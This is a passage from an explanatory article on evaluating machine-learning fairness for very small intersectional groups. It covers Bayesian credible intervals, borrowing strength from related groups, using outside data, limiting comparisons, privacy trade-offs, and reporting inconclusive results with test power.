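If any count is below 30, the evaluator uses a Bayesian test. The evaluator adds one to each count, which amounts to assuming beforehand that all rates are equally likely. A computer then draws thousands of possible sets of true rates, drawing more plausible sets more often, and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator reports a violation.

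The two branches give very different results for tiny groups. The table shows 95% intervals for a model that predicts high incomes in the Adult census data. Negative numbers mean the model predicts a high income less often for the group than for everyone else.

| Group | People | Wald interval (points) | Bayesian interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
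| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald interval for the two girls is far too narrow because, as described in the last section, a group with identical results appears to have no noise. Bootstrapping gives the same interval. The Bayesian interval is reasonably wide, but with only two people it depends heavily on the starting assumption. When the researchers based that assumption on the training data instead, the interval shrank from 68 points to between 20 and 28.

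They also compared the procedure with a fixed tolerance of 10 points, using 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed tolerance found a violation in about half of the splits, while the new procedure found none. For one large group in the Adult data, the procedure found a violation that the fixed tolerance missed, because the gap was real but smaller than 10 points.

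This is a clear statistical improvement, but for small groups it mostly prevents false alarms. It doesn't prevent all of them, since it tests every group at the same 5% level however many groups there are. The test will still usually miss a model's bad treatment of a group of ten people, so it doesn't answer the objection that small groups get less protection.

### Borrowing from related groups

To estimate precisely how well a model works for a group of ten people, evaluators have to use data on other people, which statisticians call borrowing strength. For example, if a model works well for women and for patients over 80, it probably works fairly well for women over 80.

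Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* with evaluation data on 5,000 diabetes patients. The data include 620 women over 80, of whom only 6 are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity produces 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 members.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, borrow in two steps. A regression predicts each group's rate of favourable outcomes from its attributes, as if the effects of race, gender and nationality simply added up. The model then lets a group's estimate depart from the prediction if there is enough data on that group to justify it. A simpler formula has much the same effect:

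estimate = (n × measured rate + k × predicted rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and k is the weight given to the prediction, measured in people. Suppose a hospital's model is right about six out of ten refugees, the predicted accuracy is 85%, and k is 40. The estimate is (6 + 34) / 50 = 80%. If the model had been right about 600 out of 1,000, the estimate would be 61%, because the prediction has little effect when the group has plenty of data.

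Foulds and colleagues tested how well different methods could estimate ε, the differential fairness measure, for a full dataset from 1% of it. On the Adult data, raw counts were off by 2.1 on average. Adding a constant to the counts reduced this error to 0.74, and the two-step model reduced it to 0.34. On the COMPAS data the gain was smaller, from 0.54 to 0.39. Some other models did worse than raw counts, so borrowing through a poor model can be worse than not borrowing. The researchers had no independent true value to compare with, so they used the median of all the models' full-data estimates, which favours methods that agree with the others. They also merged Native Americans into "other" because there were so few of them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for that group.

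### The moral cost of borrowing

Pulling the estimate towards the prediction can also hide the harm the evaluator is looking for. Suppose the hospital requires an estimated accuracy of at least 75%, and the other numbers are as before. The table shows how often the model fails this requirement when its accuracy is estimated from the results of ten refugees.

| True accuracy for refugees | Fails on their own data | Fails with borrowing |
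|---|---|---|
| 85% | 18% of the time | Almost never |
| 60% | 83% of the time | 5% of the time |

Borrowing eliminates nearly all of the false alarms and nearly all of the true ones. Evaluators usually estimate k from the data, based on how far groups tend to depart from their predictions. If the model serves most groups about as well as their attributes suggest, k will be large, and a single badly served group will get an estimate close to everyone else's.

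Discrimination against a particular combination of attributes is especially easy to miss. In an earlier example, a lender approved 80% of white men, white women and Black men, but only 60% of Black women. A regression that estimates the effects of race and gender from the three other groups will predict 80% for Black women too. The fewer Black women there are in the data, the closer the estimate of their approval rate will be to 80%.

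Herlihy and colleagues reduce this risk by including a term for every combination of attributes. A penalty shrinks the terms that the data don't support, but with enough data the method can recover a group's own figure exactly. They report that it is considerably more accurate than using each group's data separately, especially for small groups. Accuracy here means a low mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

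Borrowing data from other groups adds some bias but removes a lot of variance, so total error usually falls. But total error counts overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A hospital that underestimates a diagnostic model's accuracy for refugees may waste money on an unnecessary investigation, while if it overestimates the accuracy, refugees get wrong diagnoses. A prioritarian has a reason to give the second mistake more weight, and so to borrow less than a statistician would.

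Researchers can sometimes check whether borrowing data from other groups is safe. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trained models on census data from California and tested them on Black women. Models trained on the best mix of Black men and white women predicted who had public health insurance about as well as models also trained on Black women, but they seemed to do worse at predicting who had a long commute. This check requires plenty of data on the group being tested, so nobody can run it for a group of ten people.

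The safest approach is therefore to report the group's own figure next to the borrowed one and to try several values of k. In the refugee example, the estimate is 80% with k at 40 but 72.5% with k at 10. The model passes in one case and fails in the other, so the outcome depends more on the choice of k than on the refugees' own results.

### Data from outside the evaluation

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, use records of people for whom there are no predictions or outcomes. A hospital usually has many more of these. They measure the false negative rate, the share of high-risk patients whom a model fails to flag. The direct method needs group members who turned out to be at high risk and whom the model missed, and there may be only a handful. They use an equivalent formula:

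group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of missed patients) / (group's share of high-risk patients)

If the model misses 20% of high-risk patients overall, and refugees are 2% of high-risk patients but 4% of those it misses, its false negative rate for refugees is 20% × 4 / 2 = 40%.

The researchers estimate the two shares by predicting each patient's risk and group membership from medical information such as illnesses and medication. The outside records help only with predicting membership, and the method gives them less weight if they don't fit the main data well. The method assumes that group membership gives no further information about risk once the medical information is known. That may be false for disadvantaged groups, since two patients with the same recorded illnesses may face different risks if one can't read the discharge instructions. Wastvedt and colleagues report simulations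 in which the method tolerates violations of this assumption.

They applied it to a model that helped an American health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a special hospital. The main data covered 3,649 patients and the outside data another 8,449. In an earlier study they had to put everyone who was neither white nor Black into one category, but now they could use five. For Black patients, the new method made the estimate much more precise. For the roughly 55 American Indians and Alaska Natives, the old method had given an implausible false negative rate of 100% and no interval. The new method gave a more reasonable estimate, but with an interval from 0% to 100%.

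The outside data contributed almost nothing, since the method gave them a weight of 0.004 out of 1. The improvement came from the new formula and its assumption. The researchers still had to group 14 Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders with Asian patients and drop patients who had marked two or more races.

### Fewer comparisons and many groups

Some of the difficulty comes from the number of comparisons, since sixteen groups make 120 pairs. In *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (2026), Rus, Yates and de Rijke adjust data before it is used to rank people, such as job candidates, to make the ranking fairer. They compare each group with a single reference group, or compare only two groups that differ on every attribute, instead of comparing every pair. If one of those two groups is too small, they substitute a larger one.

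Using a larger group as a substitute often worked as well as comparing every pair of groups, and sometimes better. In one test on medical data, the most disadvantaged group made up 1% of the top 100 patients in the original ranking. Its share rose to 4% when the method compared all pairs, 6% when it compared two opposite groups, and 9% when it used a larger substitute, but a second method barely helped the group in the same test. On the COMPAS data, the substitute reduced the most disadvantaged group's share from 10% to 9%. Rus and colleagues suggest that a substitute can do harm when disadvantages don't simply accumulate across attributes.

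Their results concern repairing a ranking, not measuring one. A developer who uses a larger group as a substitute still needs data on the small group to check whether the repair helped it.

Wang and colleagues also recommend treating training and evaluation differently. They trained models with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, and as more than ten (Hmong, Cambodian and so on). The finest division didn't always produce the fairest model, so they advise developers to choose training categories by experiment and knowledge of the context. For evaluation, they recommend reporting results for the finest categories available, with error bars, and for the larger groups as well. Even so, in this experiment they left out any group with fewer than 300 people.

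They also warn against summarizing results for many groups by the largest gap between any two. If three groups have true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80%, the largest gap is 70 points, and it is still 70 points if the middle group's rate rises to 60%. They suggest also checking whether a model ranks groups in the same order as existing inequalities do. In one test with four groups, a fairness method cut the largest gap from about 14 points to 7. But the group with the fewest high earners still had the lowest true positive rate in every run, and the group with the most had the highest.

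When groups are each too small to test alone, it can help to check how many of them score below the average. Suppose an evaluator chooses ten small disadvantaged groups in advance. If the model serves them as well as everyone else, each has a roughly even chance of scoring below the average, and all ten would do so in only about one audit in a thousand. That result would be good evidence that the model serves at least some of these groups badly, though it would not show which ones.

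### More data and its cost to privacy

One remedy is to collect more data, but this can be slow. A hospital that sees 12 refugees a year would need about ten years to reach the 118 people required to detect a 15-point gap, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. Ten similar hospitals could reach that number in a year by pooling their records, if they all use the same model and it works about equally well in each.

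The burden also falls more heavily on small groups. To recruit 118 people, an evaluator needs about one in 170 members of a local community of 20,000, but more than half of a community of 200. Rus and colleagues note that job candidates from marginalized communities are less likely to disclose their identity because they fear discrimination. Ferrara writes that data protection rules on sensitive information severely complicate demographic audits in the European Union.

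Publishing results for a small group can also reveal what happened to individuals. If an employer reports that its software rejected all three Pacific Islander women who applied, anyone who knows that one of them applied learns that it rejected her. Replacing the number with "fewer than ten" doesn't help if readers can work it out by subtracting the other groups' numbers from the total. An evaluator could instead give the full figures to a regulator and publish less detail, though members of the group would then have to trust the regulator.

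### Evidence that doesn't need a sample

When someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking at how the model makes its decisions, which information it uses, and what the organization is known to have done.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts risk partly from the number of previous visits. Newly arrived refugees have no previous visits on record, so the model may give them low risk scores even when they are ill. A reviewer could spot this possible fault without any data on refugees, then test for it by deleting the visit history from 1,000 other patients' records and seeing how far their risk scores fall. The test would show whether the fault exists, so that the hospital could fix it, but it wouldn't measure the model's accuracy for refugees.

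Interviews and complaints can point reviewers to faults like this. They can also reveal categories that the data don't record, as travellers' accounts of the airport body scanners did. But they are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because people complain at different rates, and patients who don't know that a hospital used a model can't complain about it. So an absence of complaints from a small group is weak evidence that a model works well for them.

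Individual cases matter even when there are too few to support conclusions about the model in general. If a hospital's model was wrong about 5 of the 12 refugees it assessed, the hospital may not know why this happened or whether it will continue. But it knows that those five predictions were wrong, and it can review the patients' care without waiting for a statistically significant result.

### Reporting an inconclusive result

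The evidence will often still be inconclusive. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that evaluators publish each group's size, its measured disparity, a confidence interval, and either the power of the test or the smallest disparity the test could reliably have detected.

Suppose a hospital wants accuracy for every group to be within 5 points of a benchmark of 85%. It could report:

| Group | Patients | Measured accuracy | 95% interval | Smallest drop detectable 80% of the time | Result |
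|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | 84.8% | 84–86% | 1.4 points | Within tolerance |
| Patients over 80 | 400 | 70% | 65–74% | 5 points | Outside tolerance |
| Recent refugees | 12 | 75% | 47–91% | 35 points | Unresolved |

The confidence interval for refugees includes both excellent and terrible accuracy. With 12 patients, a test at the usual significance level detects a shortfall only if the model gets seven or fewer right. The model's true accuracy would have to be as low as 50% for that to have an 80% chance of happening. A reader who sees that the shortfall must be 35 points to be detected this reliably will not mistake a non-significant result for evidence of fairness.

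At least one company reports its results in a similar way. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes software that helps decide whether a health insurer should approve treatment in advance. Before accepting that there is no meaningful disparity between two groups, the evaluators calculate the test's power to detect a gap of a specified size, and they call the comparison inconclusive if the power is below 80%. The specified gap should be the smallest one that matters, not the measured one, because power calculated from the measured gap adds no information beyond the P value. Under this rule, the Philadelphia hospital would probably have had to call the 26-point gap in its warning system inconclusive instead of fair.

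Evaluators who adopt this rule will probably get many inconclusive results. Roy and colleagues audited clinical models across 78 groups, and 54 of them had fewer than 500 patients in the test data. The smallest group was 30 uninsured Black patients. By the earlier formula, evaluators need about 900 people per group to detect a drop from 85% to 80%, so results for most of the 78 groups would be inconclusive at that tolerance.

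When a result is unresolved, the report can also say how much more data would resolve it. If the hospital treats the 85% benchmark as exact, it needs about 50 refugee patients to detect a 15-point drop reliably. This is fewer than the 118 given earlier because only one of the two figures is uncertain. The report can say that the hospital needs about 40 more refugee patients and when it expects to have them.
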